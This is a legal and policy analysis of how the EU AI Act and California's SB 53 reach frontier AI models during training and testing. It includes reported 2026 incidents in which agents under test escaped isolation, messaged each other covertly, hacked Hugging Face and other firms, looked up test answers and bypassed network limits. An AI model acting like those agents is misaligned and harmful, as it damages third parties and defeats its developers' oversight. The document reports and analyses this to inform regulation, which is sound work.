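A company could argue this from the wording of Article 2(8). It develops the day-300 version for 70 days before supplying it, and nobody uses that version in the meantime. The argument treats the two versions as different models, which is plausible where later training greatly changes what the model can do.

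The European Commission would probably reject this argument, because its guidelines treat a checkpoint and the finished product as the same model. On this view, once the company gives a checkpoint to the Dublin engineers, the exclusion ends for the rest of post-training. The company could answer that the Commission adopted its broad idea of a model to explain how long certain duties last, and cannot use it to shorten an exclusion that lawmakers wrote into the Act.

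Even on the Commission's view, internal use would rarely bring the large pre-training run under the Act. Companies usually let staff use versions from late in training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, when pre-training is already over. If a company instead took a checkpoint halfway through pre-training, briefly post-trained it and let its Dublin staff try it, the same reasoning would end the exclusion for the remaining months of the main run. Few companies would have a reason to do this if they already had a better finished model.

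The exclusion applies again to the successor's pre-training run, even if an agent that falls under the Act designs the experiments and writes the training code. The Commission would have some indirect influence, since a signatory must assess the agent's ability to automate AI research and reduce any unacceptable risk from it. This could mean limiting what the agent may do in the new run, for example by requiring an engineer to approve its changes to the training code, but the run could continue without the agent.

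### California's rule on internal use

California's lawmakers avoided most of these difficulties by explicitly covering internal use. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks. As Pistillo points out, these include "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models. The law therefore applies even if the developer has not released the model, and nobody has to decide whether a staff tool is essential to a product.

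As enacted, California's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If the hypothetical company is large enough, it has to consider the risks of internal use from day 200, when its Californian engineers start using the agent. California may receive information about the agent while the company still has no obligations to the European Commission for that use.

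California requires the company only to describe its own approach and report on its own assessments. The company does not need the state's permission to use the model. The provision concerns use rather than training, so it does not by itself cover a model still in pre-training that nobody uses.

EU lawmakers could add a similar sentence to the AI Act, which would remove most of the uncertainty about use by staff in Dublin. Applying it to staff in California would be harder to justify, because the Act depends on a connection with the EU, and an unreleased model that a US company uses only in the US may not have one. California can regulate such use more easily because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

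## Since August 2026: what the Commission can order and whether it works during training

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against model providers since 2 August 2026. Before then, it relied on their voluntary cooperation. It can now demand information, test models, request safety measures or market restrictions, and impose fines. Lawmakers designed these powers mainly for models already on the market, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a company that is still training its model.

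All four powers apply to providers. A company whose first model is still in training is not yet a provider under the Act's definition, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. The large developers are providers because they already sell older models in the EU. But Articles 91 and 92 refer to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so being the provider of an older model doesn't automatically make a company answerable for one still in training.

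| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Fit with a model still in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The provider of the model concerned | Good for the notification duty, disputed for the rest |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The provider of the model concerned | Disputed, and of little use early in training |
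| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | In practice, providers of systemic-risk models | Doubtful |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Providers | Could at most hold up the release |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or refusal of one of the requests above | Providers | Only if the company has breached a duty that applies during training |

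### Requests for information

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold formal talks with the provider, called a "structured dialogue".

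The Commission's power to request information is easier to use during training than its other powers, because complying with the Act includes meeting the notification duty. The Commission could ask a company whether it is planning or carrying out a run above 10^25 FLOP, how much compute it has used and when it knew that it would cross the threshold. The company might object that it is not yet the provider of that model. But a court would probably allow the question, because lawmakers clearly meant the duty to apply before release, and nobody could enforce it that early if the Commission had to wait until release to ask.

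The Commission can less easily demand test results and security arrangements for an unfinished model, because they concern the systemic-risk duties and lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply during training.

The Commission can also learn about a new training run by asking about an older model. If a company uses a model it sells in the EU to write training code for the next one, the Commission can ask how the company assessed the older model's ability to automate AI research, and an honest answer would reveal something about the new run.

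But Article 91 only lets the Commission obtain written answers. According to Mondaq, Article 75a, which was not in the original Act, also lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises and interview people about AI systems under its supervision. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models, so the Office could inspect a company's premises to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the underlying model.

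### Can the Commission test a model before release?

The day after the powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page does not state whether the Commission can do so.

The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the provider's answers to an information request were not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it.

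*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026 and in effect since 10 August, sets detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It allows the Commission to request access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

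Stan's claim is most clearly right about a new version of a model already on sale. The company is undoubtedly that model's provider, and the Commission counts both versions as one model, so it can plausibly demand access to both. The claim may also hold if the company's EU staff use an unreleased model in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is much weaker for a new model that nobody uses yet. Springlex's annotated *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* includes the definition that excludes models still in development. If that definition is read literally, the AI Office has nothing to evaluate. The Commission would answer that the rules cover a model's lifecycle. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this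 in October. No court has ruled on the question.

A company can let the AI Office test an unreleased model, and may do so if it wants a smooth launch. Most early testing will probably happen this way, but it depends on the company's consent.

### Requesting measures

If talking and testing are not enough, the Commission can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

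- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all model providers and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" sounds optional, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

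The first item leaves out the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. So if a company protects its model's parameters poorly, the Commission cannot just request that it comply with the security duty. It must first carry out an evaluation, restrict the model on the market or start proceedings for a fine. Lawmakers may have intended this, since systemic-risk measures can be expensive and an evaluation provides evidence to justify them. But these steps take time, which matters most during a training run.

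The Commission can order market restrictions without an earlier evaluation, provided they are necessary and appropriate. These measures are the least suited to training, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied. At most, the Commission could restrict a planned launch, but the company could keep training the model.

### Could mitigation include pausing a run?

The second item in Article 93, on mitigation measures, is the most likely source of a power over a training run. The Act does not define these measures or limit them to the period after release. It deals with market restrictions separately, which suggests that mitigation means changes to the model or to how the company handles it. A recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya also lists the two separately.

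Article 55 also names the development of a model as a possible source of systemic risk. If the danger comes from the training itself, for example because a model learning to use tools keeps breaking out of its test environment, stopping the training may be the only measure that works. Signatories of the Code of Practice have already promised not to proceed with development while risks are unacceptable, and it would be strange if the Commission could never request the same.

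The first obstacle is the evaluation. In the early weeks of pre-training there is little to test, and a concern based only on the size of the run would hardly be "substantiated". Later there may be something to find, but the procedure is slow. Companies received the first information requests on 24 August 2026, and the Commission was still analysing their replies 77 days later, on 9 November. In that time, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would complete 53% of its run.

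If the Commission sent its first request on day 30 of that run and worked at the same pace, it would still be reading the answers on day 107. It would then have 38 days to consult the Board, get access, test the model and request a pause before pre-training ended. It might manage this, because a request to one company should go faster than one to more than 30. It could not do so during the smaller run, which takes 35 days in total.

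The Act's scope is a more serious obstacle. Article 2(8) excludes development before release, and an order to stop training would regulate that development directly. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market and by effects that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", but a model without customers barely has a value chain. The Commission could point to foreseeable effects after release, but these would more easily justify blocking the release than stopping training.

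A court would also notice that the harshest measures in Article 93 all concern the market. If lawmakers had wanted to let the Commission halt a project costing hundreds of millions of euros, they would probably have said so.

Much frontier training takes place outside the EU, where the Commission cannot send anyone to shut down a cluster. Article 93 does not let it do so inside the EU either. The Commission can only fine the company or keep the model out of the EU.

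The argument for a pause therefore probably fails for a new model in its main pre-training run, but it is much stronger for a model already on the EU market that the company is still training. The exclusion for development before release no longer covers that model, the company is its provider, and the AI Office can test it. If an evaluation found that each round of reinforcement learning was making the model better at cyberattacks, the Commission could reasonably request that the company stop that training until it had added safeguards.

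A company can also agree to a pause. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. The Court of Justice accepted in *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, that a company's commitments may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. If the same applied here, a company that wanted the case closed badly enough could bind itself to pause a training run that the Commission had no power to stop.

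### Urgent measures before a launch

Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

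This fits an unreleased model better than withdrawal or recall does. If a company had hidden a large run and was about to launch a dangerous model in the EU, the Commission might be able to stop the launch within days. The list of interim measures is open-ended, so the Commission could try to order a pause in training. But it would have to name a rule the company had broken, and the notification duty is the only one that undisputedly applies during training. Failing to notify does not by itself create a risk of serious damage.

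The legal basis for interim measures also looks weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, but neither mentions interim measures. An EU implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add important new powers, so a company whose launch the Commission blocked would have a reasonable argument in court. Refusing to obey an interim measure is also not on the list of conduct that can lead to a fine.

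### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's relevant rules, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or does not carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine for each is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but this does not appear in Article 101. He puts the 3% maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

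The procedure is slow, so a fine will usually come long after the training run. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A company that concealed a run in 2026 could still be fined in 2031.

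Daily penalties would suit an unfinished training run better, because they grow for as long as the company refuses to comply. The phrase "periodic penalty payment" appears in Article 101's rules for setting the amount, but the article does not give the Commission the power to impose one.

### What access to the EU market is worth

The Commission's most practical influence over training comes from what it can do at release. A company that wants to sell in the EU will need to deal with the AI Office then, and it is less likely to face an evaluation or a restriction in launch week if it shared its test plans during training and changed them when the Office objected. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might hurt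 more than a fine.

The AI Office has relied mainly on compliance dialogues and expects to use its formal powers when these fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that in March 2026, before the Office had those powers, an official complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information.

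The strength of this incentive depends on what the company would lose in Europe. Suppose the hypothetical company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, including €6 billion from the EU, and expects the new model to increase its sales by 10% everywhere. The AI Office wants it to pause training for 60 days to fix a security problem. The idle cluster would cost $4.8 million a day, or $288 million in total, and delaying the worldwide launch by 60 days would cost about €660 million in lost sales. The table assumes that one dollar equals one euro.

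| What the company does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Pauses for 60 days | €950 million |
| Keeps training, and launches in the EU 90 days after the rest of the world | €150 million |
| Keeps training, and leaves the model out of the EU for a year | €600 million |
| Keeps training, and pays the maximum fine | €1.2 billion |

The maximum fine exceeds the cost of the pause, so a credible threat of that fine might persuade the company to stop. But the Commission can only threaten it if the company has broken a rule, and whether a company training a new model has done so is disputed. Without the fine, the company's cheapest option by far is to finish training as planned and launch in Europe 90 days later. It can use the delay to fix the problem and prepare its paperwork.

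The numbers are invented, but the choice is realistic. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. It postponed the EU launch after questions from the Irish data-protection authority, then launched Bard there in July. The regulator got Google to change the product in Europe without slowing its development elsewhere.

Staying out of the EU market permanently costs more than staying out temporarily, and few large developers would do it over one training run. But a company that never plans to sell there, or that only wants to use the model in-house in California, has no EU sales to lose. If it has no other product in the EU, it is not a provider under the Act, so the Commission cannot question or fine it.

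### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving them, when it sent out requests for information. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Two days later, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent the requests that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late. The mistake may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend, which The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

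More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to a spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among them. The Commission did not name any recipient. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some, which suggests that cooperation spares a company some formal attention.

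On safety, the Commission asked how developers secure their models and buildings to stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. On copyright, it wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

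Some of this is relevant to training, since a thief can copy a model before it is finished. But none of these accounts mentions a question about a training run in progress, such as how much compute a company had used or when it expected to finish.

Mätzler writes that the document was headed "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, and only a request by formal decision is compulsory. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems under the Act. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to comply. In practice, the Commission still seems to want two steps. Euractiv reports that if a provider did not reply, the Commission would send a second request before considering a fine.

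Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission had not needed the second step because every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents with models in testing. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

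In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. "Investigating" probably meant gathering information, since Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal model evaluation, a requested measure or a fine under these powers.

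### Who does the work

A few dozen people handle this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Its staff have to read replies from more than 30 companies and follow at least as many models above the threshold. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

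The Commission needs equipment as well as people to evaluate models. In September it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on companies' accounts of their models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will depend more on outside experts or on the developers' infrastructure.

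The Commission does have scientific help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had been appointed lead scientific adviser. The panel can send the Commission an alert that leads to an evaluation, or ask it to request information from a provider. But its members see little of a training run from outside, so their alerts will mostly concern models that people can already use.

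The Commission also opened three reporting channels. Its general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for such complaints, but they would rarely know what the developer is training next.

The third channel, for whistleblowers, is the most likely to help during a training run. According to Help Net Security, engineers, contractors and others who work with a model provider can report a suspected breach in any EU language through a secure inbox. They can also answer the AI Office's follow-up questions there anonymously. An engineer who knows that the company started a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run without notifying the Commission could report it on the first day, and the Commission could send an information request the same week.

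## July to December 2026: incidents with models in testing and training

Until July 2026, lawyers had argued about unreleased models mostly in the abstract. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its network access. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

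### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through a channel they had set up, and looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. By 11 July they had got into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July and connected it with the Hugging Face attack the next day.

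Most of this activity came from Internal Model 1, OpenAI's name for a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release. Agents running on Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying private test data to a public page. In July, Stan described Sol as OpenAI's flagship, so it was probably on sale in the EU by then. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records OpenAI's later statement that Astra, the model it launched in September, was not involved.

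The trouble had started in reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI began in May and June for several research models. By 26 May, agents in these runs had left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent during a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that the training had rewarded these attempts.

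So the model probably learned part of this behaviour at a stage when the Act's exclusion for research and development applies most clearly. The evidence comes only from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

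### Did the Act apply to the July tests?

OpenAI probably had no Article 55 duties for Internal Model 1. The model was in testing, OpenAI did not plan to sell it, and a developer without release plans has no such duties under any of the competing readings. That could change if OpenAI built Internal Model 1 on the same pre-training run as a model it already sold in the EU. The Commission's guidelines would then treat the two as one model, and the exclusion would no longer cover it. OpenAI's account describes only the later reinforcement learning, so the Commission would have had good reason to ask about the pre-training run.

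The legal position of GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer. If it was on the EU market, further testing no longer took place "before" market placement, and OpenAI had to assess the model's risks, keep it secure and report incidents to the Commission. These duties apply to the model, and the provider is also responsible for its safeguards, so it would help OpenAI little to argue that it had tested a version without the usual safeguards, which no customer could buy.

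The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. But OpenAI had set up an isolated test and lost control of it, which is different from choosing to test in real-world conditions.

The Commission has a broader theory. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier also said that the rules can apply from the testing phase after a loss of control that affects the internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

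This theory borrows from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition only describes a kind of risk. Articles 2 and 3 determine whether the Act covers a company, and they require someone to supply a model or system. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

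Even if a court accepted the theory, it would help mainly after the damage was done. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, OpenAI had no duty under it to contain the tests properly beforehand. To fine a company for weak containment, the Commission would have to show that the security and risk duties already applied during testing. The guidelines support that view, but it loses much of its practical value when an official promises not to enforce the Act during testing.

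The July attack also came before the Commission could impose fines, and fining OpenAI for it afterwards would conflict with the principle that a penalty must already exist when the breach occurs. From August, the Commission could ask OpenAI for information about Sol, the attack and the relationship between the two models. It could also seek access to test Sol and, if an evaluation raised serious concerns, request safeguards. The Commission could use these powers even though OpenAI is based in the United States, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

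The Commission could not have ordered OpenAI in May to stop the training in which agents first got around their restrictions, because it had no enforcement powers then. Even with its current powers, it would have needed to connect those research models to a product on the EU market. OpenAI itself eventually restricted access to the parameters of Internal Model 1.

### An agent in training gets past its restrictions

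On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The news agency Press Trust of India reported this that month, citing OpenAI's own account, and said OpenAI had stopped the run. OpenAI then paused all "other" training in which its most capable models could use tools. The word "other" suggests that the affected run also involved one of those models.

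The Commission's options depend on the model's history. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the agent ran on a new version of Astra, and Astra was already available in the EU, the Commission could have demanded details of the training environment and access to the model. After an evaluation, it could also have requested that OpenAI halt the training until it added safeguards. If OpenAI was training a new model, the exclusion would apply. The Commission could have asked about little beyond the notification duty, such as how much compute the run had used and when OpenAI had told the AI Office about it.

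The Commission's escape theory hardly helps here, because a few queries to a chatbot would not noticeably affect the EU market, even if the agent's ability to send them is worrying. For the same reason, the event may count only as a near miss, which has no reporting deadline under the Code of Practice. But a regulator trying to prevent accidents would want to hear about such events, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

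An order would also have come too late, because OpenAI stopped the run before the Commission could have completed even the first step of its procedure.

### A release that did not happen

GPT-6.1 Astra came much closer to public release. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

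The Commission's powers fit a model at this stage better than one in early training. If OpenAI had gone ahead with a launch in the EU, it would have had to give the AI Office a Model Report with its evaluation results, normally by the release date. The model's name also suggests that it is an update of GPT-6 Astra. If both versions come from one pre-training run, and GPT-6 Astra was on the EU market, the Commission could have demanded access to the update before its launch. It could also have restricted the launch in the EU if it considered this necessary and appropriate.

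The Commission could not have prevented OpenAI's American staff from using GPT-6.1 Astra, or ordered more training to fix the problem in a model that OpenAI had decided not to sell. OpenAI's decision may even leave the Commission knowing less about the model. OpenAI does not have to submit a new Model Report unless it releases the model, so the test results that worried OpenAI might reach the AI Office only if the Office asks for them, or if OpenAI has to include them in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

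### How OpenAI paused its own training

OpenAI stopped some of its cybersecurity tests on 19 July, the day it noticed the suspicious activity. In August it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause lasted two weeks. The company moved staff to security and alignment work and kept running smaller training experiments to test its new safeguards. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

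The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and everyday running of OpenAI's most capable models wherever they could use tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked the pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

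OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, and its September pause applied to work in which models use tools, which they normally don't do during pre-training. OpenAI had paused the kind of training in which its agents had misbehaved. Neither announcement clearly covered a large pre-training run, although headlines described a halt to the training of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI may therefore have continued to pre-train a successor.

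OpenAI made these decisions itself. It credits the security company CrowdStrike with helping its investigation and mentions no EU authority. The dates don't indicate a European role either.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 21 July | Finds the intrusion, stops tests and discloses its part in the attack | |
| 31 July | | Says it is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
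| 18 August | Announces the pause in reinforcement learning | |
| 24 August | | Sends its first information requests to the industry, according to Mätzler |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest reinforcement learning run | |
| 20 to 25 September | Stops one run, then pauses much other work | |
| 9 October | | Holds a special meeting with its scientific panel |
| 6 November | | Sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents |

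The Commission may have had some informal influence through the talks on 31 July. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed it by then, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But nothing public indicates that the Commission asked for a pause, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, since the agents had attacked its infrastructure too.

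A company can stop a run quickly once it decides to. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But before July, almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led to the investigation. OpenAI also restarted its cybersecurity tests on 8 July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier signs that the company missed. An outside authority would have been most useful during those weeks, but only if someone had told it what was happening.

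### Brussels responds

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, said Europe had met the attack with "silence", Soares (2026) reported in late July in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to urge them to use the new enforcement powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

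More incidents came to light in the following weeks. Anthropic reviewed over 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Meta and independent testing organisations when she addressed the Commission's scientific panel in October, and that the targets included European websites.

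The panel met on 9 October to discuss loss of control, model monitoring, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel's experts warned that the leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

Accounts differ on when the Commission began asking about the attacks themselves. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation five days later. But in November Virkkunen said that the earlier requests had been general and that the questions of 6 November were the ones about incidents. The October reports may therefore refer to the August requests. According to Constantin,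 the Commission had asked in those requests, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company can only report what it has noticed, so incident reporting is a weak safeguard during training, however short the deadline.

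Regnier nevertheless called the rules "fully fit for purpose". Von der Leyen proposed talks with the leading developers about pacing the technology's growth, which would depend on their agreement. The Commission also wants 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. By early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed extending the Act to models before release, or to have announced a revision of the guidelines to include its escape theory. Such a revision would let companies see the full argument, but guidelines cannot override Article 2(8).

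### Parliament turns to liability

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, disagree with Regnier. They argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". They want the EU to revive its plans for AI liability rules, which would make it easier for victims to hold developers responsible for harm. The Commission proposed a directive on the subject in 2022 but later withdrew it. Benifei argued for a new attempt in an October podcast with Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Jahangir noted that the debate now included harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

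A new liability law could avoid the question of when a model reaches the market by letting companies claim compensation when agents damage their systems, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. The company's loss is the same in both cases, and the prospect of paying compensation would give developers a reason to contain their tests better. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

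Liability rules would not require companies to report a dangerous training run to the Commission or let the Commission order a pause. They also work badly for disasters so large that no company could pay for the damage. The liability proposal therefore fills a different gap from the one left by the exclusion in Article 2(8), which its supporters cite to justify it.

It is uncertain whether the proposal has a majority. Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the centrist parties were divided. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of von der Leyen, has criticised the neglect of liability and the Act's enforcement, which he says is "not on the level" he would like.

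In November, Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. The call was part of a resolution mainly about AI in public institutions, which passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Such an agreement could in principle cover training wherever it takes place. The resolution does not bind the Commission or the member states, or change the Act.

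### Arguments for leaving development out

Scannell's objection is mostly about what lawmakers agreed to. He says the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. On this view, if the EU wants to regulate such tests, it should amend the law. Companies would then know their duties in advance, and Parliament and the governments could debate the costs. This is a good objection to the Commission's theory, but it does not count against amending the Act.

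Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, supports liability rules but points out that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. Other EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection, can apply to an incident before then. Defenders of the exclusion can use both points to argue that EU law may still cover what the AI Act does not. However, those laws are better suited to dealing with the consequences of an attack than to regulating the decision to keep training an agent that has started to evade its restrictions.

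Tighter regulation would also have economic and diplomatic drawbacks. Stricter rules for development might lead companies to move more of it out of Europe if other countries don't follow, and most frontier training already takes place elsewhere. President Donald Trump opposes regulating the industry, and he warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different digital law in July. According to *The New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation.

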